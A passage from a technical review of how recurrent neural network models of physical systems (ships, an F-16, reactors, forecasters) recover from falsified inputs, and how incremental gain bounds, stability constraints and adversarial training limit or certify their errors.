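| Mean absolute error | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Recovery time, readings 1 too high | 21.31 | 17.04 | 9.31 | 4.49 | 0.86 |
| Recovery time, readings 5 too high | 22.91 | 19.74 | 8.11 | 4.74 | 1.04 |
| Recovery time, readings 9 too high | 24.39 | 17.33 | 8.11 | 4.90 | 1.04 |
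| Largest deviation, readings 1 too high | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Largest deviation, readings 5 too high | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.83 | 3.05 | 1.30 |
| Largest deviation, readings 9 too high | 1.23 | 0.82 | 3.30 | 5.88 | 2.80 |

The network trained with the penalty recovered more than 20 times faster than the ordinary one, and about five times faster than the best network trained on pulses. But while the readings were false, its predictions moved two to seven times as far as the ordinary network's. The paper's conclusion that its approach gives better resilience under any noise conditions is therefore true of recovery time but not of the largest deviation. Even a deviation that lasts one second can make a planning system reject a safe manoeuvre.

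A simple filter shows why fast recovery and large deviations tend to go together. Let the estimate be $\hat x_{k+1} = a\,\hat x_k + (1-a)\,y_k$, where $y_k$ is the sensor reading, and make the reading 1 unit too high for 11 steps. With $a = 0.99$, the estimate is off by at most 0.10 but then takes 234 steps to return to within 0.01 of the correct value. With $a = 0.9$, it is off by as much as 0.69 and takes 41 steps. The error summed over all steps is 11 in both cases. For the smallest false reading, the ordinary network and the three trained on pulses follow this pattern, with larger deviations in the networks that recover faster. The penalty did better than this pattern suggests, giving faster recovery, smaller deviations and a lower prediction error than training on pulses of up to 10 units.

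The guarantees were much weaker than the measurements. For the network trained with the penalty, the upper bound on recovery time was 19.32, about 19 times the longest time measured. The other four networks failed the test, with spectral radii between about a million and three trillion, but all of them recovered. Radii this large occur when the calculation can't rule out a forget gate that is almost exactly 1, because $\bar c$ is divided by the gate's distance from 1. Such a network could in theory take a long time to recover, but the weights alone don't show whether any realistic input would cause this.

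### Longer windows and longer forecasts

In the recovery experiments, the true inputs returned after the disturbance ended. A forecaster that takes its own predictions as input can make an error grow after the last measurement. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, analyse this for Spacetime, a state-space model. State-space models are related to RNNs; their hidden state follows a linear law, and the nonlinear functions sit between the recurrent layers. Spacetime's encoder reads the last $\ell$ measurements. Its decoder processes the encoder's output and then takes its own predictions as input for as many steps as the forecast requires.

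To get an exact result, Anand and Pappas replace the nonlinear functions with ones that change nothing. The forecast is then a matrix $H$ times the input window, and the worst perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1 moves the forecast by the largest singular value of $H$. The effect of the measurement at position $j$ in the window on the forecast at step $i$ is

$$H_{ij} = C_d\,(A_d + B_d K_d)^{\,i} \sum_{k=j}^{\ell-1} A_d^{\,\ell-1-k}\, B_d\, C_e\, A_e^{\,k-j}\, B_e$$

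where the matrices with subscript $e$ belong to the encoder, those with subscript $d$ to the decoder, and $K_d$ feeds the decoder's predictions back in. The powers show where errors can grow. $A_e$ and $A_d$ are multiplied once for every step that an altered measurement spends in the window. If either has a spectral radius above 1, the worst error can grow exponentially with the length of the window. $A_d + B_dK_d$ is multiplied once for every forecast step, so if its spectral radius is above 1, the error can grow exponentially with the forecast horizon.

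One of their forecasting models uses 84 hours of electricity data to predict the next 12. An encoder with a factor of 1.05 would amplify a change to the oldest measurement about 57-fold. The same factor in the decoder's feedback would amplify an error only 1.7-fold by the last forecast. For a 900-step forecast like the ship's, a feedback factor of 1.01 would amplify an error more than 7,000-fold in a linear model. In an RNN with tanh functions, the growth would stop earlier.

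Anand and Pappas then trained simplified linear models on a noisy sine wave, varying either the window length or the horizon, and attacked them with projected gradient ascent. The error rose steadily with both. This agrees with the theory, but the reported spectral radii don't fit the explanation. When they varied the window, the encoder's spectral radius was between 0.87 and 0.93, so it was stable and can't have caused exponential growth. The feedback loop was unstable, at 1.09 to 1.16. When they varied the horizon, the feedback loop was at almost exactly 1, and the encoder was unstable, at 1.04 to 1.06. The figures would fit if the paper had swapped the two experiments. If it hasn't, the error may have grown with the horizon because a longer forecast has more values to add up.

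They also show that a decoder with more state variables could be more vulnerable, but increasing the number from 2 to 6 raised the error only from 4.04 to 4.11.

An error can also build up in the hidden state while the output looks almost normal. Suppose an encoder's output is $y_k = u_k - 1.39\,u_{k-1}$, and an attacker adds 0.01 to the input, then 0.0139, then 0.0193, multiplying by 1.39 each time. After the first step, each addition exactly cancels the effect of the one before, so the attack no longer affects the output. By the 15th step the attacker is adding 1.0. When the additions stop, nothing cancels the last one, and the output jumps by 1.4. Control engineers call this a zero dynamics attack. Anand and Pappas found that one of their trained encoders had the weakness it requires, with the same growth factor of 1.39. Anyone monitoring only the output won't notice the attack until it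 ends. The additions have to keep growing, though, so a small perturbation budget rules out a long attack.

### Systems that have to remember

After a real gust, an accurate model's predictions have to recover as slowly as the ship regains its speed, whereas they should ideally recover at once after a falsified wind reading. The input sequences can be identical in the two cases, so no setting of the forget gate is right for both.

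Zhang and Xu (2026), in *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?*, describe this limit geometrically. Two hidden states are equivalent if they lead to the same predictions for every possible future, and a network can safely remove any difference between them. Shrinking a difference that changes the future removes an error but also destroys memory. If the hidden state has $d$ dimensions and the future depends on $k$ of them, exact correction can remove errors in at most $d-k$ independent directions. For example, if a network has 100 hidden numbers and a ship's future depends on ten quantities, exact correction can remove errors in at most 90 directions, and an error in the other ten looks exactly like a different state of the ship.

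There is also a limit on how slowly an RNN's memory can fade. In *Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and Li (2023) measure a system's memory by switching on a constant input and checking how fast the output is still changing after a time $t$. They prove that if RNNs can approximate a system stably, so that small changes to the weights don't ruin the approximation, the system's memory must fade exponentially. *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) had proved this for linear RNNs. The memory of some physical systems fades more slowly over long periods. After a short burst of heat, the rise in a very thick wall's surface temperature shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so it takes about 10,000 minutes to fall to 1 per cent of its value after one minute. An RNN can imitate this for a limited time by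 combining several factors close to 1, but those factors also preserve the effects of disturbances.

A change in a ship's heading does not fade. If a rudder movement turns the ship by 10 degrees, it stays turned until something turns it back, so the corresponding factor is exactly 1 and no δISS model can reproduce this behaviour. Frank and colleagues' models avoid the problem by predicting the turning rate, which does fade, and computing the heading separately by summing the predicted rates. An error in that sum remains even after the network has recovered. If the predicted turning rate is wrong by 1 degree per second for ten seconds, and the ship then sails straight at 5 metres per second for 13 minutes, the predicted position is nearly 700 metres off.

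When a system does forget, enforcing stability in a model of it may reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) designed a network whose gates depend only on a layer's input, not its hidden state, which makes the network δISS for any weights. On a simulated chemical reactor, it scored 95.6 per cent on a measure of fit, compared with 96.5 per cent for an LSTM trained with a stability penalty. However, the guarantee doesn't usefully limit recovery time. Training could still produce a forget gate of 0.9999, and an error would then take 46,050 steps to fall to 1 per cent of its original size.

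In one case, enforcing stability even went together with better accuracy. De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, modelled an industrial oven that shrinks plastic film around bottles. The stability property they used is weaker than δISS because it keeps the state bounded but doesn't require different runs to converge. LSTMs trained with a penalty for violating it predicted the temperatures better than those trained without one. But the researchers chose the network size and learning rate for the penalised version and reused them for the other, and they tested on a single experiment. The oven is also a favourable case because it is sampled only every 30 seconds. If each step multiplies an effect by 0.95, the effect takes 45 minutes to fall to 1 per cent of its original size in the oven model, but only 90 seconds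 in a ship model that takes one step per second.

Conditions like these require errors to shrink for every allowed input. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) notes that some newer recurrent models, whose rate of forgetting depends on the input, may hardly forget at all on certain inputs and still be stable on average. Requiring stability only on average would allow longer memory, but it would offer little protection against an adversarial search, which can target the inputs that stop the model from forgetting.

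New measurements can remove errors that the network can't remove by itself. Terzi and colleagues add a correction to the LSTM's gates that depends on the difference between the measured and predicted output. They prove that the estimated state converges to the true one if the real system behaves exactly like the LSTM. The correction helps a controller but not a 15-minute simulation, which receives no measurements. It also gives an intruder who can falsify the measured output another way to alter the hidden state.

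## Can a limit be proved on what any input sequence can do?

An attack shows that a model's gain is at least the largest ratio the search found. For many recurrent models, engineers can also prove an upper limit that holds for every input sequence of any length. The proof compares two runs of the model and tracks how far apart their states can get.

### Deriving the bound

Revay and colleagues start by splitting the network into a linear system and its activation functions, the tanh or ReLU functions that make it nonlinear:

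$$
\begin{aligned}
x_{k+1} &= A x_k + B_1 w_k + B_2 u_k\\
v_k &= C_1 x_k + D_{12} u_k + b\\
y_k &= C_2 x_k + D_{21} w_k + D_{22} u_k\\
w_k &= \phi(v_k)
\end{aligned}
$$

The vector $v_k$ holds the inputs to the activation functions $\phi$, and $w_k$ holds their outputs. The simple RNN described earlier has this form. Its hidden state $h_k$ is the state $x_k$, with $B_1 = I$, $C_1 = U$, $D_{12} = W$, $C_2 = V$ and zeros for the other matrices. An LSTM doesn't have this form, because its gates multiply one changing quantity by another.

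Suppose we run the model twice from the same starting state with different inputs, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the runs. The bias $b$ cancels, which is a good reason to compare two runs instead of measuring the distance from a resting point. Nonzero biases can move a network's resting point or leave it without one (*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, 2026).

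The linear equations hold for the differences too, but the activation functions need more care. If the input to a tanh function rises by 1, the output may rise by 0.76 or by almost nothing, depending on where the input started. The slope of tanh always lies between 0 and 1, though, and so does that of ReLU. Each $\Delta w_i$ therefore lies between zero and $\Delta v_i$, which means that

$$\Delta w_i\,(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \ge 0$$

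The proof uses nothing else about the activation functions. Multiplying each of these inequalities by a positive number $2\lambda_i$ and adding them up gives

$$2\,\Delta w^\top \Lambda\,(\Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0$$

where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of the $\lambda_i$.

The next ingredient is a storage function, $V_k = \Delta x_k^\top P\,\Delta x_k$, which measures how far apart the two states are. The matrix $P$ must be positive definite, so that $V_k$ is positive whenever the states differ. It resembles the energy in a stretched spring, although it need not correspond to any physical energy. The aim is to find $P$, $\Lambda$ and $\gamma$ such that, at every step,

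$$V_{k+1} - V_k \;\le\; \gamma\,|\Delta u_k|^2 - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,|\Delta y_k|^2$$

The stored energy can rise by at most the energy the input difference supplies minus the energy that leaves through the output. Control engineers call a system with this property dissipative. In *Regularised neural network-based nonlinear system identification with prior system knowledge*, Frank, Holicki and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Jan Willems's work of 1972.

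Adding up the inequality over all steps makes the intermediate storage terms cancel:

$$V_N - V_0 \;\le\; \gamma \sum_k |\Delta u_k|^2 - \frac{1}{\gamma} \sum_k |\Delta y_k|^2$$

Both runs began in the same state, so $V_0$ is zero, and $V_N$ can't be negative. Rearranging gives $\|\Delta y\|_2 \le \gamma\,\|\Delta u\|_2$, so $\gamma$ is an upper limit on the incremental gain. If the starting states differ, as they would if an attacker falsified the lead-in data, the bound on $\|\Delta y\|_2^2$ gains only an extra term $\gamma V_0$.

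### The matrix inequality

Checking the energy balance for every possible pair of runs sounds hopeless, but it comes down to one condition on the weights:

$$
\begin{bmatrix} P & -C_1^\top\Lambda & 0\\ -\Lambda C_1 & 2\Lambda & -\Lambda D_{12}\\ 0 & -D_{12}^\top\Lambda & \gamma I\end{bmatrix}
- R_x^\top P\,R_x - \frac1\gamma\,R_y^\top R_y \succ 0
$$

Here $R_x = [\,A\;\;B_1\;\;B_2\,]$ holds the weights of the state equation side by side, and $R_y = [\,C_2\;\;D_{21}\;\;D_{22}\,]$ holds those of the output equation. The sign $\succ 0$ means that the whole matrix is positive definite. Multiplying it from both sides by the vector of $\Delta x_k$, $\Delta w_k$ and $\Delta u_k$ turns each part into one term of the balance:

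| Part of the inequality | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| $P$ | Energy stored now |
| $\gamma I$ | Energy that the input difference supplies |
| $2\Lambda$ and the blocks with $C_1$ and $D_{12}$ | The limits on the slopes of the activation functions |
| The product with $P$ in the middle | Energy stored at the next step |
| The product with $1/\gamma$ in front | Energy that leaves through the output difference |

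For a ship model with six inputs and 100 hidden values, this matrix has 206 rows, however long the simulation lasts.

### A system whose gain we know

The model $x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + b\,u_k$ with output $y_k = x_k$ has an exact incremental gain of $|b|/(1-|a|)$, so it makes a good test. It has no activation functions, and $P$ is a single number. The condition (with $\ge$ instead of $>$, to include the limiting case) becomes

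$$P\,\Delta x^2 + \gamma\,\Delta u^2 - P\,(a\,\Delta x + b\,\Delta u)^2 - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\Delta x^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

for all $\Delta x$ and $\Delta u$. Some algebra shows that a suitable $P$ exists exactly when $\gamma \ge |b|/(1-|a|)$, so here the method finds the true gain. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the smallest possible $\gamma$ is 1, the matching $P$ is 10, and the left side simplifies to

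$$0.9\,(\Delta x - \Delta u)^2$$

This is never negative, and it is zero only when the two differences are equal. The system approaches that state under a long, steady push, so the certificate also shows which attack is worst. With $a = 0.99$, the smallest $\gamma$ is 10, as in the earlier example of a model that forgets too slowly.

An attack gives a lower bound on the gain. A constant push gives a ratio of 0.85 over 50 steps and 0.986 over 500, approaching the proved upper bound of 1. The attack and the proof alone are enough to show that the true gain lies between 0.986 and 1.

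With a tanh function added, the model becomes $h_{k+1} = \tanh(0.9\,h_k + 0.1\,u_k)$. The values $P = 10$ and $\lambda = 10$ still prove a limit of 1, and small inputs come as close to it as they did in the linear model. For $h_{k+1} = \tanh(2h_k + u_k)$, no $P$ and $\lambda$ satisfy the condition for any $\gamma$. No finite limit exists for this model, because a tiny change in input can decide which of two resting values it settles at, and the difference then lasts forever.

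### Enclosing the true gain

Every trained model that has a certificate satisfies

$$\text{empirical gain} \;\le\; \text{true gain} \;\le\; \text{certified bound}$$

Revay and colleagues report both upper and lower bounds for the recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) they trained on the F-16 data. The table gives the results for the version that allows loops among the activation functions and the version that doesn't.

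| Certified limit | Highest gain found, no loops | Highest gain found, loops allowed | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 88–91% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 86–88% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 90–92% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 44.6 | 74–75% |
| 100 | 60.56 | 57.9 | 58–61% |
| None set | 91.0 | 85.26 | – |

In the first row, the true gain of the loop-free network lies between 8.8 and 10, so even a perfect attack could raise the estimate by at most 14 per cent. With a limit of 100, the attack reached 60.56, so the true gain could be up to 65 per cent higher. Revay and colleagues prove that the networks in the last row also have a finite gain, but they don't calculate a bound.

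The gap at 100 may look worse than it is, because the researchers imposed that limit and might have been able to prove a lower one after training. Frank and colleagues calculated such a lower limit in their 2026 study, using a model of four masses on springs. (They bound the plain gain, which compares a run with zero rather than with another run, but the reasoning is the same.) They imposed a limit of 12 during training, then fixed the weights and looked for the smallest limit that still satisfied the inequality, which was 2.26. Gradient ascent found a gain of 1.61. The imposed limit was more than seven times as high as this gain, while the smallest provable limit was only 1.4 times as high.

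The paper calls the attack's result an "empirical upper bound", but it is a lower bound on the worst case, because a search can miss the worst input. No attack on the 2022 ship models came close to the limits, and repeating the second calculation for those models would show how much of the gap was real.

### Why bounds are often loose

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a network without memory, as Revay and colleagues note, so practical methods compute an upper bound instead. The inequality above discards a lot of information.

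Much of the looseness in the bound comes from how the proof treats the activation functions. For example, in the network $y = \tanh(u+5) + \tanh(u-5)$, the first function is steep only when $u$ is near −5 and the second only when $u$ is near 5, so the output changes at most about 1.00 times as fast as the input. But the biases of 5 and −5 cancel out of the proof, so it has to allow for both functions being steep at once and gives a bound of 2. A network with hundreds of activation functions has many more combinations of slopes that the proof must allow but no input can produce.

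All tanh functions in a network are copies of the same rising curve, so a function that receives a larger input also returns a larger output. This fact allows a proof about the plain gain to use Zames–Falb multipliers, which permit nonzero entries outside the diagonal of $\Lambda$. They can't be used in a proof about the incremental gain, because a function whose input changes more may be on a flat part of the curve, where its output changes less. Frank and colleagues tried the extra multipliers on their plain gain bounds, which improved very little. For the masses on springs, the bound fell from 2.26 to 2.25, and for a pendulum the bounds with and without them coincide in their plot. They nevertheless write in their conclusion that the multipliers lowered the bound on all datasets.

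A bound can also be exact but far too high for practical purposes, because it covers inputs that never occur. Suppose $h_{k+1} = \tanh(0.9\,h_k + 0.1\,u_k + 3)$, and the standardised input stays between −1 and 1. The tanh function then stays on the flat part of its curve, and the gain is about 0.0002, while the certified limit is 1. An input near −30 would make the function steep enough for the gain to reach that limit, but this would require a wind 30 standard deviations below the average.

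Limiting the inputs in the proof should help in such cases. Hamelbeck and Schiffer tried this for their tank models. They used the allowed input range to calculate which values could enter each tanh function, and then found the function's smallest and largest slope over those values. If the values lie between 1 and 2, for example, the slope lies between 0.07 and 0.42 instead of between 0 and 1. But the bound fell by only 1.1 per cent on average. Their inputs were normalised to lie between −1 and 1, where tanh is steepest, so most of the dangerous inputs were within this range. They conclude that such a small gain doesn't justify giving up a limit that holds for all inputs.

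### Checking a model after training

For fixed weights, the search for $P$, $\Lambda$ and the smallest $\gamma$ is a semidefinite program, which is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a poor local optimum as gradient ascent can. If the solver finds no solution, the model may still have a finite gain that this kind of proof can't establish. Frank and colleagues know of no method that would give a tight gain bound for the LSTM they compare their model with. The LSTM stability condition described earlier guarantees recovery but doesn't give such a bound.

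Hamelbeck and Schiffer's method, RNN-SDP, avoids the storage function by unrolling the RNN into one long feedforward network with a layer for every time step. It applies the slope limits to all the layers together. A single semidefinite program then bounds the change in the last output, and repeating it for every shorter length bounds the changes in the earlier outputs. The bounds it produced for the tank models exceeded the attack's result by at most about 30 per cent on average.

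The drawback of this method is the size of its matrix, which has $mN + n(N+1)$ rows for $m$ inputs, $n$ hidden values and $N$ steps. A 900-step run of a ship model with 100 hidden values would need 95,500 rows, compared with 206 in the storage-function method. The longer calculation may be worthwhile for a short forecast inside a controller.

Their bound also counts an error in the starting state as part of the perturbation, so it measures something slightly different from the effect of the inputs alone. In the linear example with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the worst ratio of the last output change to the combined change in starting state and inputs is 0.91 after one step, 0.41 after ten and 0.23 in the long run. The incremental gain over the whole sequence is 1. Hamelbeck and Schiffer saw the same decline in their RNNs, and it levelled off after about ten steps. The high values for short sequences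 are therefore the relevant ones for an engineer who restarts a model at every control step, as in model predictive control.

### Building the limit into training

During training the weights change as well, and their products with $P$ and $\Lambda$ in the inequality make the problem non-convex. In their 2020 paper, Revay and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the state equation by an extra matrix $E$ and learning products such as $EA$ and $\Lambda C_1$ instead of the weights themselves. In these variables, the set of networks that satisfy a slightly stricter form of the inequality is convex.

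They then added a barrier to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \|\tilde y - S(\tilde u)\|^2 - \alpha \log\det M$$

Here $\tilde u$ and $\tilde y$ are the recorded inputs and outputs, and $M$ is the matrix that has to stay positive definite. As the weights approach the edge of the permitted region, the determinant of $M$ goes to zero and the loss rises without limit. Whenever the model had not improved on validation data for ten epochs, the researchers divided $\alpha$ by ten so that the weights could move closer to the edge. After each update, the program still has to check that $M$ is positive definite and shorten the step if it isn't. The 2022 ship models probably got stuck at this point.

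RENs avoid the edge altogether. For any matrix $X$ and any small positive number $\epsilon$, the matrix

$$H = X^\top X + \epsilon I$$

is positive definite. Revay and colleagues let the training program choose $X$ freely, and then read the network's weights off the blocks of $H$ in such a way that the inequality must hold. A linear system with one state shows how this works. Take any $X$ with two rows and two columns, and set

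$$a = \frac{H_{21}}{\tfrac12\,(H_{11} + H_{22})}$$

In a positive definite matrix, $H_{21}^2$ is smaller than $H_{11}H_{22}$, and the square root of that product is at most the average of $H_{11}$ and $H_{22}$. So $a$ always lies between −1 and 1, and the system is stable. For example, if $X$ has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), $a$ is 2/3 when we ignore $\epsilon$. Ordinary gradient descent can now change $X$ in any direction without checks or shortened steps. To also limit the gain, the construction adds terms that depend on $\gamma$.

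RENs allow connections between activation functions within a time step. These connections enter the inequality through a matrix $D_{11}$, which turns the block $2\Lambda$ into $2\Lambda - \Lambda D_{11} - D_{11}^\top\Lambda$. The connections also make RENs slow. If they form loops, the program has to solve an equation at every time step to find values that agree with each other. Without loops, it can compute the functions one after another, but this makes poor use of a graphics processor, which is fast because it does many calculations at once.

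*R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) removes these connections. Its robust recurrent deep network replaces the single activation functions with an ordinary feedforward network of several layers. Other researchers had already developed feedforward networks that never amplify a difference between two inputs. If the linear part also shrinks every difference it sends back, a disturbance gets smaller each time it goes round the loop, and the whole model is stable. This requirement is less strict than it sounds, because training adjusts both parts together and the signals between them can be rescaled to satisfy it.

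| Task | REN, time per step | R2DN, time per step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 vibration | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22 times |
| Estimating the state of a chemical reaction model | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30 times |
| Feedback control | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 46 times |

On two image tasks, where the networks read a picture one pixel at a time, R2DN was 27 and 14.5 times faster. At the speeds measured on the F-16 task, a 900-step simulation would take about 0.25 seconds with a REN and 0.01 seconds with R2DN. This difference also matters for an attack that has to run the model thousands of times.

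R2DN was slightly less accurate than the REN on the F-16 data and on one of the image tasks, and more accurate at estimating the state of the reaction. But Barbara and colleagues compared only models with guaranteed stability and no set limit on the gain. They describe how to impose a limit, and warn that a tight one may reduce accuracy because their construction then omits the direct linear path from input to output. These experiments don't show whether R2DN would match the REN's results at a limit of 10 or 40.

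### Does a limit have to cost accuracy?

The gain-limited models of the F-16 and the patrol ship were less accurate than comparable models without a limit. Some of this loss is unavoidable if the limit is lower than the real system's gain. An engineer can reduce the loss by making the limit depend on frequency. Revay and colleagues show how to do this by placing linear filters before and after a gain-limited network. A model of an aircraft wing could then respond strongly near the wing's resonance and weakly at other frequencies. The F-16 experiments don't include this variant.

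Prior knowledge about the system can also help. Frank had expected a linear approximation of the system to restore the lost accuracy, and Frank and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study. In their hybrid model, a known linear system predicts the motion, and an RNN connected to it in a loop learns only what the linear system misses. The inequality applies to the combined model.

They compared it with an LSTM, a gain-limited RNN without prior knowledge, and ReLiNet, in which an LSTM sets the coefficients of a linear system at every step. The table gives each model's error relative to the typical variation in the outputs, first on ordinary test data and then on out-of-distribution data.

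| Model | Pendulum | Masses on springs | Patrol ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.021 / 0.175 | 0.021 / 0.491 | 0.462 / 0.562 |
| Gain-limited RNN | 0.599 / 0.697 | 0.097 / 0.222 | 0.504 / 0.642 |
| ReLiNet | 0.024 / 0.189 | 0.055 / 0.228 | 0.378 / 0.422 |
| Hybrid model | 0.019 / 0.040 | 0.057 / 0.155 | 0.427 / 0.534 |

For the pendulum and the springs, the hybrid model performed best on new data, where the forces were weaker or stronger than in training. The pendulum comparison is unfairly favorable to it in one respect, because the researchers found no settings with which the gain-limited RNN trained properly.

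On the ship, prior knowledge lowered the gain-limited RNN's error by about 15 per cent on ordinary data and 17 per cent on new data. This hybrid model beat the LSTM, but ReLiNet and a version of ReLiNet with guaranteed stability both did better. So Frank's expectation was partly right. The linear ship model works with forces, while the data contain only wind, propeller and rudder measurements, so the RNN still has to learn how these turn into forces. Frank and colleagues also suspect that a single gain for all inputs and outputs is too coarse for a ship, and suggest a separate limit for each input-output pair.

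All these models predict the roll rate poorly, which is not apparent from the average error. Their roll rate errors are between 0.98 and 1.27, about what one would get by always predicting the mean roll rate, so the differences between the models in this table hardly matter for anyone worried about heavy rolling.

The error also depends on how the training program handles the constraint. Under the same limit of 12, the hybrid model of the springs had an error of 0.449 with the inequality in its original, non-convex form and 0.104 with a convex form. The first model's gain was below 1, far from the limit, so the limit itself can't explain the larger error.

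Other recent work reports little or no loss of accuracy. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks* (De Carli, Previtali and colleagues, 2026) derives stability conditions for a network with fewer gates than an LSTM, and reports accuracy comparable to that of other recurrent networks on the Silverbox benchmark. These conditions do not enforce a chosen limit on the gain. *Physics-informed structured learning of a class of recurrent neural networks* applies its stability condition to each component of a plant and to the connected whole, so the model can keep the plant's known structure.

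### Systems that are stable only in a region

A ship rights itself after a moderate roll and capsizes after a large one. No model with a global stability guarantee can reproduce both. A small example has the same property:

$$x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k + 0.6\,\operatorname{dzn}(x_k) + u_k$$

The deadzone function dzn(x) is zero when x is between −1 and 1, x − 1 when x is above 1, and x + 1 when x is below −1. Without input, a state that starts between −1.2 and 1.2 returns to zero, and one that starts outside that range grows without bound. If the state starts between −1 and 1 and every input is between −0.1 and 0.1, the state stays between −1 and 1. A steady input of 0.11 eventually pushes it out of that range.

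Frank, Shakib and Staab (2026), in *Learning the dynamics of nonlinear systems with regional stability guarantees*, train RNNs with guarantees of this limited kind. They argue that recordings cover only part of a system's possible states, so nobody can confirm from them that the system is stable everywhere. Their proof replaces the slope limits with a tighter condition on the deadzone function that holds only in part of the state space. It yields an ellipsoid of states and a limit $\delta$ on the size of the inputs:

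$$\delta^2 \le (1-\alpha^2)\,s^2$$

The number $s$ sets the size of the ellipsoid, and $\alpha$ is the factor by which the state shrinks per step when there is no input. A state that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside as long as every input is within the limit. With $\alpha = 0.97$, the inputs may be as large as $0.24\,s$. Training finds the ellipsoid together with the weights.

In a test on 900 simulated runs of a system with two states, the regional model had an error of 0.00057, compared with 0.0164 for a globally stable model and 0.0016 for a model without constraints. The globally stable model predicted that the state would settle even in runs where it diverged. This is strong evidence against a global constraint on such a system, but the test was easy for the regional constraint because the simulated system has the same form as the model, including the deadzone functions, and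 satisfies the regional conditions itself. Tests on recordings of a real machine are still to come.

The regional certificate also guarantees less than a gain limit. It shows that no allowed attack can drive the state out of the ellipsoid, but two nearly equal input sequences could still lead to quite different predictions inside it. Work on control systems addresses both issues. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2024) derives global and regional stability conditions for loops that contain an RNN. *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with closed-loop regional incremental ISS* (Ravasio, Farina and colleagues, 2025) designs controllers that keep the effect of input differences bounded within a region. A comparable certificate for a learned ship model would probably be more useful than a global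 gain limit or a guarantee that the state stays bounded.

### A certified model can still be wrong

None of these proofs refers to the real system, so a certificate becomes informative about errors only in combination with other knowledge. If the real system's incremental gain is at most $\gamma^*$ and the model's is at most $\gamma$, then for any perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $\varepsilon$,

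$$\text{error} \;\le\; \|S(u)-S^*(u)\| + (\gamma + \gamma^*)\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose the original prediction was off by 1, both gains are at most 10, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The error under the worst attack is then at most 3. If the model's gain were 980, as in the simple RNN of the F-16, the same formula would allow an error of up to 100. So a low certified gain protects predictions close to recorded data, provided the real system's gain also has a known limit.

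Revay and colleagues face the same issue when they use a REN as an observer, a program that estimates a system's unmeasured state from its measurements. All runs of a stable observer converge to each other whatever state they start from, but they converge to the true state only if the observer also reproduces the system's equations. If its error in a single step is at most $\rho$ for every possible state and input, the estimate is eventually wrong by at most

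$$\frac{2\rho}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\bar\sigma(P)}{\underline\sigma(P)}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the factor by which differences shrink per step and the square root depends on the largest and smallest singular values of $P$. If these are equal and $\rho$ is 0.01, the limit is 0.2 for $\alpha = 0.9$ and 2 for $\alpha = 0.99$.

In a simulation, their REN estimated the state of a chemical reaction at 51 points from one measurement in the middle and the known values at the ends. It started from a completely wrong state and soon followed the true one, whereas a plain simulation from the same wrong start never caught up. Stability guaranteed only that the REN would forget its starting state. Its accuracy after that depended on the training data, which can show that $\rho$ is small at the sampled points but cannot show that it is small everywhere.

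The limit can be wrong too. Frank and colleagues assume the engineer knows an upper bound on the real system's gain, and use 10 for the hybrid model of the pendulum. The pendulum's equation, as they print it, has very little damping, and its gain is about 100 for small pushes at its natural frequency. A model with a limit of 10 can't reproduce the resulting swing. Their tests on new inputs couldn't reveal this, because each lasted 5 seconds (500 steps of 0.01 seconds) and one full swing takes 6.3 seconds.

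## Does training on perturbed inputs make models more reliable?

A proved limit on the gain restricts a model everywhere, including in weather that no ship will meet. Adversarial training is less strict. Engineers search for the inputs that the model predicts worst, train it on them, and repeat. If $S_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $(u, y)$ is a recorded input sequence with its output, the aim is

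$$\min_\theta \sum_{(u,y)} \;\max_{\|\vartheta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \|S_\theta(u+\vartheta)-y\|^2$$

Finding the inner maximum is an attack like those described earlier. Finding the outer minimum is ordinary training with the perturbed inputs held fixed. Each weight update can change which perturbation is worst, so the search then has to start again.

Adversarial training is slow because an attack with 100 gradient steps takes about 100 times as much computation as the weight update that follows it. The patrol-ship LSTM took 28 minutes to train, so adversarial training with 100-step attacks would take about two days. Unlike training under a proved bound, it also gives no guarantee about perturbations that the attack missed.

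### Which output is correct for a changed input?

The formula compares the prediction for the perturbed input with the recorded output, or label, $y$. This is right if an intruder falsifies the model's data, because the real system doesn't change. Anand and Pappas train their electricity forecaster for this situation. They train it on clean data, attack it, and then continue training on the attacked measurements with the true future values as labels. Their search for an attack stops when a detector would raise an alarm, rather than at a fixed limit on the perturbation's norm. This training lowered the forecaster's mean absolute error under attack by up to 10 per cent.

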